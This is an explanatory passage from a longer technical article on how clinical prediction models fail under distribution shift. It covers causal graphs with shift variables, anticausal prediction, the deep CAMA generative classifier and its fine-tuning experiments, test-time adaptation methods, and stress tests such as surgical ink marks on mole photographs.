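| Risk from the marker alone, at either clinic | 10% | 10% |

At the second clinic, the model ranks these patients in the wrong order. Recalibrating the marker cannot fix this, because the marker indicates the same thing at both clinics. The second clinic can drop the prescription from the model or use its own records to learn what a prescription indicates there.

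### Marking where a change enters the graph

Butler and colleagues represent such changes with shift variables, which they draw as squares in a causal graph. A shift variable labels the environment, say 1 for the clinic that prescribes late and 2 for the clinic that prescribes early. It has no probability distribution, because it only records which clinic the data came from. An arrow from a shift variable to a second variable means that the second variable's distribution, given its other causes, can differ between environments. Leaving the arrow out is the stronger claim, because it means the second variable's mechanism is the same in every environment.

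In one of their examples, smoking causes lung cancer and lung cancer causes weight loss. If a screening programme starts accepting people who never smoked and a wider range of ages, doctors will find some cancers before the patients have lost much weight. The graph must therefore include an arrow from screening policy to weight loss. In the detector example, the arrow from the environment points to the disease when prevalence falls, to the reading when the device changes, and to the drug when prescribing differs.

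The graph for their dementia model has the same structure as the drug example:

prescribing policy → donepezil ← neurodegeneration → blood marker

neurodegeneration → severe dementia within two years

Nobody observes neurodegeneration directly. Donepezil use and the blood marker both help with prediction because they reflect it. Butler and colleagues prefer the marker because, in the causal graph, the clinic's policy affects donepezil use but not the marker.

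The skin-cancer model has a more awkward graph:

disease → skin appearance → image

skin appearance → ink marks → image

clinic → ink marks

The biopsy result used as the label also depends on the disease, and it may correlate with the clinic if clinics differ in whom they refer or biopsy. The causal path from disease through skin to image should be stable, but the path from clinic through ink to image is not. Because the ink is part of the image, Butler and colleagues suggest painting it out with image-editing software, or training on images from several clinics that use ink differently so that the network learns to ignore it. They also ask whether enough signal remains once the ink is removed.

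### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Bayes' rule could correct the predictions for the fall in prevalence because the disease causes the marker, not the other way round. The general principle comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which assumes that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how common the cause is. A change in one therefore gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

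If the inputs cause the outcome, P(Y|X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. Predicting a heart attack in the next ten years from age and cholesterol roughly fits this case. If the outcome causes the inputs, P(X|Y) should stay the same when P(Y) changes, but P(Y|X) will not. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction and recommend modelling P(X|Y) first, then applying Bayes' rule. Most diagnosis is anticausal, and so is one of their examples, reading handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7.

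They warn that a model may need refitting for new patients even when P(Y|X) is the same in both places. If it was fitted to limited data, it may have learned a simple rule that works only for the kinds of patient it saw most often.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) applies the principle to the usual measures of performance. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend on P(X|Y), whereas calibration depends on P(Y|X). When the mix of patients changes, a diagnostic model should therefore keep its AUROC but lose its calibration. A prognostic model predicts a future outcome from its causes, so its AUROC should change, but it should stay calibrated if it was well calibrated to begin with and the new patients resemble some in the training data. If a model's AUROC and calibration both stay the same at a new hospital, the patients there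 were probably much like the old ones, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

Van Amsterdam compared this theory with 1,170 external validations of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the relative change in AUROC between the original study and the validation was about eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data contained no usable figures on calibration.

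However, reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity do vary with prevalence, as van Amsterdam acknowledges. This may be because clinics with few cases see mostly early ones. If the marker in the detector example averages 1 in early cases instead of 2, sensitivity drops to 50%, and correcting for prevalence no longer gives the right risks.

Many models mix causes and effects, for instance by using both smoking and a cough to predict lung cancer. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) gives the factorisation for such a model when the environment affects only the causes:

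P(causes | environment) × P(outcome | causes) × P(effects | outcome)

Once the causes and effects of a patient's outcome are known, the chance of that outcome depends only on the second and third terms. Those terms are the same everywhere, so the model can safely use all its inputs.

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, let the last term vary between environments as well. In their example, the proportion of smokers differs between hospitals, but smoking leads to lung cancer in the same way at each. Only the chance of cancer given smoking is then stable, and a model that also uses the effects can make large errors. Wong and colleagues point out that importance weighting on every input can make even a model that relies only on smoking look unstable, so they base the weights on the stable inputs alone.

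### Patient characteristics that affect the scan

Age, sex and weight can influence both the disease and the scan. Developers often leave them out, or train the network to ignore them so that they cannot become shortcuts. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make a model less robust.

They call such a characteristic V and first consider the case where V causes the disease, Y. For example, a high body mass index can thicken the wall of the heart's main pumping chamber. It also affects the electrocardiogram (ECG), X, which records the heart's electrical activity. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X,V) is proportional to P(Y|V) × P(X|Y,V). If the new hospital differs only in having heavier patients, neither term changes, so a model that includes body mass index remains correct. A model that uses only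 the ECG has to average over body mass index, and that average changes when the patients are heavier.

If V and the disease are associated only through some other factor, and the strength of that association varies between hospitals, P(Y|X,V) also changes and including V can do harm. Methods that train a network to ignore V are meant for this situation, but they assume that the disease is equally common everywhere. Blaas and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for much of medicine, since an older population will usually have more heart disease.

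In one of their simulations, V caused the disease, and a high reading suggested disease in patients without V but health in patients with it. V was present in 40% of the training patients. When it was present in more than 80% of the test patients, a model that left V out did worse than random guessing, while one that included it did as well as possible. A method designed to ignore V was generally not robust either. When they simulated a V that was merely associated with the disease, neither including it nor leaving it out was reliable.

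Blaas and colleagues found that adding age to a model improved its results on real ECGs slightly for some diagnoses and not for others. They used 21,837 recordings and raised the share of test recordings from patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. They confirmed that this shift had not changed how common each diagnosis was at a given age, but the check was almost certain to pass because they had created the shift by selecting recordings on age alone. A hospital with older patients may also differ in other ways.

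### Causes that nobody recorded

A confounder is a hidden factor that influences both the inputs and the outcome. If it becomes more or less common, all four probabilities can change at once. Van Amsterdam mentions predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, both of which result from smoking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have yellow fingers, that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer, and that yellow fingers and lung cancer have no other connection.

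| | Half the patients smoke | One in ten smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with yellow fingers | 26% | 7% |
| Patients with lung cancer | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Lung cancer among those with yellow fingers | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Lung cancer among those without | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Yellow fingers among those with lung cancer | 46% | 27% |

Every figure differs between the two hospitals, although smoking has the same effects in both. Correcting for the new prevalence would fail because P(X|Y) has changed, and reweighting on yellow fingers would fail because P(Y|X) has changed. Recording who smokes solves the problem.

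Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated a more extreme case. The outcome rose with the input inside every environment, but the hidden factor made the pooled data slope the other way (Simpson's paradox). An ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and three methods designed to generalise behaved similarly. Giving the regression a summary of each environment's inputs, such as their average, recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden factor, improved predictions further. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model facing hidden confounders should learn what is specific to each environment instead of looking only for a relationship that holds in all of them.

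They also measured all four types of shift in eight real datasets, found every type in each dataset, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. The sign is weak, because a rise in prevalence that coincided with a new device would also change all four probabilities without a confounder.

### Whether robustness requires causal knowledge

These results all start from a causal graph and derive which predictions survive a change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead start from a decision-maker that copes with change and prove that any such decision-maker must have learned a causal model. If it always makes the best possible decision, an investigator can work out the causal graph and its probabilities from those decisions alone, for every variable that affects how well the decisions turn out.

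The proof works by finding the point at which a decision changes. Suppose an alarm system makes the best decisions by sounding whenever the risk exceeds 10%. An investigator describes to it a hypothetical ward where a randomly chosen share of the patients has been made healthy and the rest left alone, and then varies that share. If the system stops sounding the alarm just as the share reaches 50%, the risk it assigns to an untouched patient must be 20%, because half of 20% is 10%. Repeating this with other variables reveals the remaining probabilities and, from them, the arrows.

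The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The decision-maker does well under every "local" intervention, which sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms its values (for example, by adding 1 to a reading), and under every random mixture of such interventions. These cover all the relevant variables, including those it can't observe.
- It knows which change has occurred.
- Its decision doesn't affect the things that determine whether the decision was good. Labelling a scan meets this condition, but giving a drug does not.
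- The best decision is not the same in every environment.

Even then there are exceptions, but only for finely balanced probabilities that would almost never occur by chance. Richens and Everitt show that if a decision-maker is slightly worse than the best, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak arrows may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for good decisions after such changes.

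Their medical example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To judge these patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same across all such changes would need equivalent knowledge.

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows what has changed. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls this assumption unnatural because real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt had already argued that knowing the change can only make the task easier, so any knowledge needed then is also needed when the change is unknown. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the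 assumption and studies what an agent must remember when it has only its own past experience. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, which is closer to treatment decisions.

The commentary also criticises the phrase "world model", because the theorem is about behaviour. An investigator can reconstruct a causal graph from the network's decisions, but the network need not contain or use anything like that graph.

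Butler and colleagues cite the theorem to support their claim that causal reasoning is necessary for a model that has to generalise under a large enough set of shifts. Most clinical models face a much smaller set. A mammography model that works on three makes of scanner hasn't been shown to work under every possible intervention on every variable, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned the causes of breast cancer. The theorem also doesn't show how to train a robust model. Richens and Everitt point out that ordinary data on two variables generally aren't enough to determine which one causes the other, so a developer needs further assumptions or data from interventions. Admission rules and other forms of selection are not naturally represented as interventions.

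### Incomplete graphs and mild shifts

The practical objection is that nobody has the true graph. Butler and colleagues accept that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that professional norms and hospital policies may be hard to represent as arrows. For example, if the two dementia clinics also send blood samples to different laboratories, the marker is unstable too, and a developer who trusted a graph that omits this difference will have removed one unstable input but kept another. Comparing the marker in patients at the same stage of disease, using records from both clinics, could reveal the missing arrow.

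Unstable inputs can also be worth keeping. The clinic in the earlier example gives its drug to 60% of severe cases and 10% of other patients. If the new clinic gives it to 50% and 15%, the true risks there for patients with a marker reading of 1 are 27% on the drug and 6% off it. The old model, which uses the unstable input, predicts 40% and 5%, while a model using only the marker predicts 10% for both groups. The old model is closer in both groups, although it was further off in both at the clinic where the link reversed.

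Real data give some support to using more inputs. Reddy and colleagues tested XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on tabular data from new environments. Its average accuracy was 69.9% with only the inputs that were clearly causes of the outcome, 76.7% when inputs that were arguably causes were added, and 77.0% with all inputs. With a neural network, adding the remaining inputs to the clear and arguable causes lowered accuracy slightly, from 73.8% to 73.3%. These results are stronger evidence against using only clear causes than for using shortcuts.

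Butler and colleagues recommend building a baseline model from the stable inputs, then testing how much performance a model that also uses the unstable inputs would lose if those inputs changed. If the likely loss is small, developers may keep the unstable inputs. But the size of the change depends on the new clinic, and developers without data from it can only guess.

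## Experiments on digits and synthetic measurements: the deep CAMA model

Dropping an unstable input loses information, but keeping it requires an assumption about how much it will change. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this choice with deep CAMA, a "causal manipulation augmented model". It keeps the input, treats whatever altered it as a hidden cause, and estimates that cause from new, unlabelled data.

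### How the model represents a manipulation

Most medical networks are discriminative, meaning they compute the probability of the target Y directly from an input X. Deep CAMA is a generative classifier, which learns how each possible Y would produce X and then uses Bayes' rule to infer Y from X.

In the digit experiments, X is an image and Y is the digit it shows. M stands for causes of the image that someone could alter artificially, such as the digit's position, and Z for all other causes, such as the writer's style. For a medical scan, M might be the scanner's settings and Z the patient's anatomy. The model multiplies four factors:

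p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) p(z) p(y) p(x|y, z, m)

The last factor is a neural network that generates an image from a digit, a style and a manipulation. The manipulation M is a list of 32 numbers and the style Z is a list of 64, and none of these numbers has a meaning assigned in advance.

Multiplying p(m) by p(y) treats the manipulation M as independent of the answer Y. The two may be dependent in the training data, for example if a hospital keeps its newest monitors for its sickest patients. Zhang and colleagues argue that this dependence doesn't matter, because a valid manipulation is an intervention on M, which removes any arrow from Y to M but leaves p(x|y, z, m) unchanged.

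### Training with the manipulation switched off

If all the training images are clean, the model sets M to zero, written do(m=0). Training should then make the observed images and labels as probable as possible:

log p(x, y|do(m=0)) = log ∫ p(x|y, z, m=0) p(y) p(z) dz

The integral runs over every possible writing style, and a computer can't evaluate it exactly. A helper network, q, therefore proposes styles that could plausibly have produced the image. Training raises a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can never exceed the true value:

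ELBO(x, y, do(m=0)) = average over z from q of [log p(x|y, z, m=0) + log p(y) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y, m=0)]

The first term is high when the model can reconstruct the image from the digit and the proposed style. The terms in p(z) and q together penalize styles that are unlikely or too closely tailored to one image. The gap between the bound and the true value shrinks as q approaches the true distribution of styles for an image.

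Developers can also include manipulated images. They have to label these images as manipulated but don't have to describe the manipulation, because a helper network, q(m|x), estimates M from the image.

This network estimates M from X alone, as if knowing Y would not help. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the causal graph doesn't imply this. The simplification suits digits better than blood tests. One can see that a digit is off-centre without knowing which digit it is. But a high blood test reading suggests a faulty device if the patient is healthy and is only weak evidence of one if the patient is sick.

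### Prediction by Bayes' rule

To classify a new image, the model draws one estimate of M. For each of the ten digits it then draws several styles and calculates how probable the image would be:

p(x, y) ≈ average over the sampled z of p(x|y, z, m) p(y) p(z) / q(z|x, y, m)

Some styles come up more often than others when sampling from q, and dividing by q corrects for this. Each digit's probability is its score divided by the sum of all ten scores. If 7 scores 20 times as high as 1 and the other eight scores are negligible, the model gives 7 a probability of about 95%.

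### Fine-tuning on data without labels

A model trained on centred digits has never had to learn what M does. Zhang and colleagues let it learn this at test time from unlabelled images. Since the digit is unknown, the model adds up the bounds for all the possibilities:

ELBO(x) = log Σ exp ELBO(x, y), summed over every possible y

It then maximises a weighted average of this quantity on the new images and the ordinary ELBO on labelled training images. Only the networks that process M change. The parts that describe how digits and styles produce images stay fixed, which should preserve what the model has learned about digits.

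This is domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model with data from the place where it will be used. Domain generalisation is harder because the model has to work there without such data. Hospitals can't always adapt a model, even when the method needs no labels. Butler and colleagues point out that privacy rules such as the European Union's GDPR may prevent retraining on patients' data, since a retrained model might memorise personal information.

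Fine-tuning can also go wrong when the disease becomes more common, because p(y) stays at its training value. In the earlier detector example, a rise in the average reading could mean either more disease or a device that reads too high. Deep CAMA can only adjust M, so it may treat the rise as a device error and lower a patient's estimated risk when the risk should go up. The digit experiments could not reveal this problem, because the shifted test images contained roughly the same proportion of each digit as the training images.

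### Results on shifted digits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When Zhang and colleagues added vertically shifted digits to deep CAMA's training data, the model improved on vertical shifts and remained robust to horizontal ones. The standard network tended to get worse on one shift after training on the other.

Trained only on centred digits, without fine-tuning, deep CAMA was slightly better than the standard network on vertical shifts. According to the appendix, the results are not meant as a claim of "superior robustness of generative models to unseen manipulations without fine-tuning". Fine-tuning on unlabelled digits with the same shift as the test digits clearly improved the model's performance.

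The paper describes the model as robust to "unseen" manipulations, but it uses the word in more than one sense. Although the shift was absent from training, the model that did best had then adapted to images with that same shift. Fine-tuning on vertical shifts left its accuracy on horizontal shifts the same as with no fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning needs little data. By default the researchers used half of the shifted test images, but 1%, or about 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, was enough to learn the shift. This is perhaps the most useful result for medicine, because a hospital could collect 100 unlabelled scans from a new machine within days. But every digit in a test moved in the same direction, and a new scanner rarely changes images so simply.

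The comparisons leave some doubt about what produced the gains. In the appendix, two other models with hidden variables, a conditional variational autoencoder and a deep variational information bottleneck, performed almost as well as deep CAMA on vertical shifts. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper called these results "very tight" and recommended giving the rival models the same fine-tuning as deep CAMA. The published appendix doesn't report that comparison. Another reviewer suspected that a standard network trained on both shifts would be robust to both.

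### Results on adversarial attacks

The researchers attacked the models with two methods. The fast gradient sign method alters every pixel in a single step, and projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. On digits, deep CAMA withstood both attacks much better than the standard network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy on clean digits didn't change.

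That fits with an earlier paper, *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), which introduced a similar model without a separate M and found that it resisted attacks better than discriminative networks.

Generative classifiers of this type are less accurate on natural photographs. They get fewer than half of the clean images right on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour photographs, so Zhang and colleagues used only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA classified 88.85% of the clean images correctly, and a standard convolutional network 95.60%. Deep CAMA was more robust under attack, and fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 percentage points to its accuracy, but the strongest attack still succeeded after fine-tuning.

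In the published NeurIPS reviews, the meta-reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper offered another explanation for the robustness. Networks may become more fragile as they become more accurate, so a weak classifier could look robust for that reason alone. The digit results don't settle this, because digits are easy to classify, and the two-class test is compatible with it. The meta-reviewer also asked for comparisons with other defences against attacks and for a check on how much predictions depend on the random draws of M and Z.

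Because these attacks depend on Y, they fit the theory poorly. Zhang and colleagues concede that their design excludes such attacks, even though the model did well against them.

### The version for tables of measurements

For tables of measurements, deep CAMA sorts the columns by their place in the causal graph. Parents (A) are causes of the target (Y), children (X) are its effects, and co-parents (C) are other causes of those effects. If the target is pneumonia, vaccination is a parent because it lowers the risk, blood oxygen is a child because pneumonia reduces it, and altitude is a co-parent because it also reduces blood oxygen. Once a model has all of these variables, no others in the graph improve its prediction of Y.

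The factorisation becomes:

p(a) p(c) p(z) p(m) p(y|a) p(x|y, c, z, m)

Suppose that patients at a new hospital have different values of C. Leaving Z and M aside, Bayes' rule gives:

p(y|a, x, c) = p(a) p(c) p(y|a) p(x|y, c) / Σ p(a) p(c) p(y′|a) p(x|y′, c)

where the sum runs over every possible target y′. Since p(a) and p(c) are the same in every term, they cancel:

p(y|a, x, c) = p(y|a) p(x|y, c) / Σ p(y′|a) p(x|y′, c)

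The frequency of each value of C no longer matters. If the model has learned p(x|y, c) exactly, its predictions remain correct however C changes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that healthy people at sea level have an average blood oxygen of 97% and people with pneumonia 93%, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. In the mountains, both averages are 4 points lower. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a reading of 93% has a 45% risk of pneumonia at sea level and a 1.5% risk in the mountains. Both risks stay the same if the hospital starts to treat more mountain patients.

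But a discriminative network that receives A, X and C estimates the same quantity, p(y|a, x, c), and with enough data from every altitude it would be just as robust. Deep CAMA's advantage must come from how it handles altitudes that were rare or absent in training. It can learn that altitude lowers everyone's readings by a certain amount and apply that rule to higher altitudes, whereas the discriminative network has to extrapolate the boundary between sick and healthy. "Learned exactly" is therefore a demanding condition, since the rule must also hold at altitudes where there were no data to check it.

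### Results on synthetic measurements

Zhang and colleagues wrote that no real dataset had a known causal graph, so they generated 1,000 records of their own. They used 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. The target had five classes and depended on a parent made up of five numbers. It also had ten children and five co-parents. Each child was a quadratic function of the target and the co-parents, plus random noise.

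One test shifted the co-parents and let the children change accordingly. The standard network's accuracy fell drastically as the shift grew, while deep CAMA stayed much more accurate, as the derivation predicts. Another test shifted only the children. Deep CAMA was again much more robust, even without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning improved it further without reducing its accuracy on unaltered records. It also did better against adversarial attacks on the children and co-parents. The paper shows these results as curves.

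Zhang and colleagues compare the shifts to differing standards for subjective quantities, such as pain scales. The comparison works for the children, whose recorded values changed while the target did not, but not for the co-parents, whose true values changed and affected the children, much as moving to the mountains would affect patients' blood oxygen. A change of scale would be more like recording altitude in feet instead of metres, which has no effect on blood oxygen. The experiment didn't test that kind of change in the co-parents, which would make the learned p(x|y, c) wrong for the recorded C. M acts only on X, so it could not represent the change directly.

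The researchers also deliberately gave deep CAMA wrong graphs. When they labelled some children as co-parents, accuracy fell, but the model still beat the standard network as long as the error was not too severe. Swapping children with co-parents was a harsher error. With one pair swapped, the model remained competitive with the correct version, but with more pairs swapped it became much less robust. A hospital couldn't easily tell how wrong its own graph was, since it would have no correct one to compare it with.

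These tests favour deep CAMA in several ways. The data came from a process with the same structure as the model's graph. Apart from random noise, no hidden causes affected the children, so the tests did not check whether the model can separate Z from M in tabular data. The standard network may also have done poorly partly because it had only 450 training records.

Real measurements with a known causal graph now exist, though not from patients. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, describe two computer-controlled devices in which researchers can alter physical variables and record the effects. They also checked each device's causal graph by experiment. One device, a light tunnel, has 38 variables and 57 arrows in the configuration that *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) used to test methods for tracing faults. Such a device could show whether deep CAMA copes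 with real sensors and noise, but it involves no referrals or missing tests.

### Whether the causal graph does any work

The meta-reviewer called the causal side of the paper "somewhat decorative", which seems right for the digit experiments. The paper notes that do(m=0) gives the same probabilities as ordinary conditioning on m=0, because no arrow points to M in the model. Anyone who split a model's hidden variables into two groups and fine-tuned one group would reach the same equations without mentioning causes.

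The criticism is less convincing for tabular data, because there the graph determines whether a column is a parent, a child or a co-parent, and the experiments with wrong graphs show that mistakes reduce accuracy. The meta-reviewer also complained that the model is never used to answer questions about true interventions or counterfactuals. That applies to both versions, though a classifier may not need to answer such questions.

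### Which clinical changes the model covers

Many of the clinical changes described earlier are not valid manipulations. "Yes" in the table means that the change fits the model's assumptions, not that anyone has tried it on patients.

| Change | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New device or software | Yes, for effects of the disease | The device acts as M |
| Drifting EEG voltage | Yes | M can represent an offset |
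| Self-report or a new observer | Yes, if the choice doesn't depend on the patient's condition | M must be independent of Y |
| New pain scale | Yes, if the whole ward switches | A scale chosen because a patient can't speak may depend on Y |
| Age and background | Yes, if recorded and correctly placed in the graph | p(a) and p(c) cancel |
| Prevalence | Only by hand | Staff can replace p(y), but fine-tuning does not |
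| Severity and referral | No | The stage of illness belongs to Z, and p(z) is fixed |
| Testing habits | No | The model has no variable for the decision to test |
| Admission rules | No | Selection links causes that the graph treats as independent |
| Treatment policy | No | The link between disease and prescription changes |
| More sensitive diagnosis | No | The link between disease and recorded stage changes |
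| New disease definition | No | Y itself changes |

The deep CAMA model succeeds most clearly on rescaled readings. If a laboratory starts to report a marker in different units, a few unlabelled results may be enough for the model to learn the conversion, though converting by formula is safer when staff know the new units.

A new definition of sepsis is beyond the model's reach, because it leaves no trace in the unlabelled data used for fine-tuning.

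Dermatologists at the new clinic still draw ink around moles that look suspicious, so M and Y remain linked and the factorisation is wrong. The link is less obvious here because the ink doesn't alter the mole. Zhang and colleagues leave manipulations that depend on the target to future work.

Changes in recording habits are also a problem for deep CAMA, which represents the recorded value as X but does not represent why someone recorded it. According to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), such changes alter both the recorded inputs and their relationship to the outcome.

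### Generative classifiers on medical images

Later research has tested the generative part of deep CAMA on real medical images. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a discriminative network learns little more once a shortcut gives the right answer for most training examples. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it must also learn the features that matter.

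They trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, on pathology slides from three hospitals. To classify a slide, the model removes noise under each possible label and picks the label that gives the smallest error. On slides from a fourth hospital it was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a standard discriminative network. On slides from the three training hospitals, the figures were 98.3% and 95.2%. The results on this dataset were noisy, but the gap at the new hospital is large. The model had no causal graph, no M and no fine-tuning, which suggests that part of deep CAMA's appeal may come from being generative rather than causal.

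Li and colleagues also show when the advantage disappears. Their simulation had one feature that reflected the true class and a shortcut feature that agreed with it 90% of the time. When the true feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and changed data. The generative classifier gives the most weight to the feature that agrees with the label most consistently. In medicine, that feature may be the shortcut, because early signs of disease are often faint and variable.

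Accuracy need not suffer as it did for deep CAMA on colour photographs. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers*, Favero, Saremi and Kaczmarek (2025) found diffusion models competitive with leading discriminative classifiers on chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because a diffusion model has to process each image many times for every possible label. Li and colleagues call the computation required "currently impractically high".

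### Separating the patient from the hospital

Deep CAMA works as intended only if manipulations end up in M and everything else in Z. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) restates the known problem that data alone do not determine the hidden variables in a deep generative model. Different arrangements of these variables can fit the data equally well unless the designer imposes further structure. Deep CAMA imposes some by holding M at zero for clean images. When Zhang and colleagues reset M to zero for shifted digits, the model redrew the same digits in the centre, which is good evidence of separation, but a reviewer warned that Z might still absorb part of a manipulation. This is more likely with hospital data, because no hospital's records are "clean" in the way centred digits are.

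Some successors use data from several hospitals instead of a clean reference. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026), who did not work on deep CAMA, distinguish a patient's physiology from the practices of the hospital that records it. They penalise their model for retaining information that reveals the hospital. This raised the AUROC on health records from other institutions by up to 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The penalty could also remove useful information if one hospital has sicker patients.

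*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to deep CAMA because it models an unobserved disease state, but it focuses on who enters a dataset, a change that deep CAMA leaves out. Its simulations linked background factors such as age to the disease in the training data and reversed the link in the test data. Given the true hidden variables, an uncorrected version of the model recovered the disease state with an AUROC of 0.043, which means it ranked almost every pair of patients the wrong way round. DISCERN's correction raised the AUROC to 0.883.

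The correction failed when the model had to learn the hidden variables itself, with an AUROC of 0.118 in the same type of simulation. The information was still present, since a classifier trained with labels from the test population could extract it, but it was not in the form the method requires. Even with the true variables, the correction hardly changed prediction of the recorded outcome (AUROC 0.780, compared with 0.779 for ordinary training).

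Zhu and colleagues then trained the model on one database of real intensive-care records and tested it on another. It predicted deaths better than a matched standard model, with AUROC gains of 0.036 and 0.035 in the two directions. They describe these results as exploratory and say the results don't verify that the model recovers a clinical disease state. The gains may be real, but given the failure in simulation, they can't confirm the causal theory.

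### Test-time adaptation since deep CAMA

An ordinary discriminative network can also be adapted by updating only part of it, without a causal model. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) adapts such a network from its early layers upwards. The early layers detect simple features such as edges, and if they can recover the same edges from a darker or blurrier image, the later layers may not need to change. Deep CAMA's fine-tuning is based on similar reasoning.

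Other researchers adapt the image instead of the network. *Test-Time Adaptation in Optical Coherence Tomography Using Trajectory-Aligned Time-Independent Flow* (2026) does this for retinal scans from different hardware. Its method first matches the brightness distribution of a new scan to a reference, then uses a generative model to make the scan resemble the training images. The method is tested on medical data with a real change of instrument, but it does not use a causal graph.

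An explicitly causal method can still rest on assumptions that may not hold in hospitals. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) tries to remove features that are not causally related to the label. It assumes that the causal features are equally common in training and use, and that their relationship with the label stays the same. Together these assumptions imply that the label is equally common too, so they exclude a second hospital with more disease, as does the fixed p(y) in deep CAMA.

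The method in *AutoAdapt* (2026) needs labels to adapt. It chooses among existing models and fits them to a small group of patients at the new site whose outcomes are known. The target outcome may differ from the one used in the original training, so the method can in principle handle a new definition of disease, which deep CAMA cannot. But the hospital has to wait for outcomes or pay someone to label the records.

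Causal generative models may also be useful for testing other classifiers. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026), Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues trained an image generator on real chest X-rays, with a graph in which age, sex, race, lung size and fluid around the lungs all affect the image. For each patient they generated 16 versions of the X-ray with different ages and sexes but the same disease status, and recorded how a classifier's predictions changed. They then deliberately biased classifiers in nine steps of increasing severity. The average loss over the generated images rose in a mean of 8.66 of the nine steps across repeated runs, compared with 6.33 for the loss on the original images. The test depends on the quality of the generator. If making a patient look older also makes the lungs look sicker, a sound classifier will appear biased.

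## Stress tests that alter medical inputs on purpose

Ibrahim and colleagues had to generate their altered X-rays because nobody can image the same patient at two different ages. Many other changes need no generator. A researcher can misspell a word in a question, draw on a patient's skin before taking a second photograph, or alter the image file afterwards. In a study that Physician's Weekly summarises, researchers superimposed scale bars on photographs of moles.

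A stress test changes one aspect of an input without changing the correct answer, then counts how many outputs change. Since the patient, the disease and the rest of the record stay the same, the alteration must have caused any change in the output. A comparison between two hospitals can't isolate a cause this way.

Counting the answers that change when a question is altered is harder with language models, because they choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently when it is repeated. Researchers therefore also need to measure how often answers change when the question stays the same. Accuracy is a poor substitute for counting changed answers. If rewording 100 questions turns 12 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only 2 points, although at least 22 answers have changed.

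A large effect may also matter little if the alteration is rare in practice, and the test doesn't measure how often it occurs. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, point out that many tests limit only the size of a change, such as the number of altered characters in a text. The resulting examples may not resemble anything in a clinic. They prefer to start from a list of likely problems for each task. For a chatbot that advises on over-the-counter medicines, their list includes typing errors, missing patient information and questions about drugs that don't exist. Of the roughly 50 biomedical models they examined, 31.4% had no robustness assessment, and only 5.9% had results on shifted data.

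### Ink around a mole

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested the effect of the ink marks that appear in Butler and colleagues' skin-cancer graph. They photographed 130 moles with and without marks in gentian violet, a dye surgeons use to draw on skin, and also cropped the marks out of the photographs. The network that scored the images had been trained on more than 120,000 others and was already approved as a medical device in Europe.

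| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Benign moles flagged, out of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUROC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

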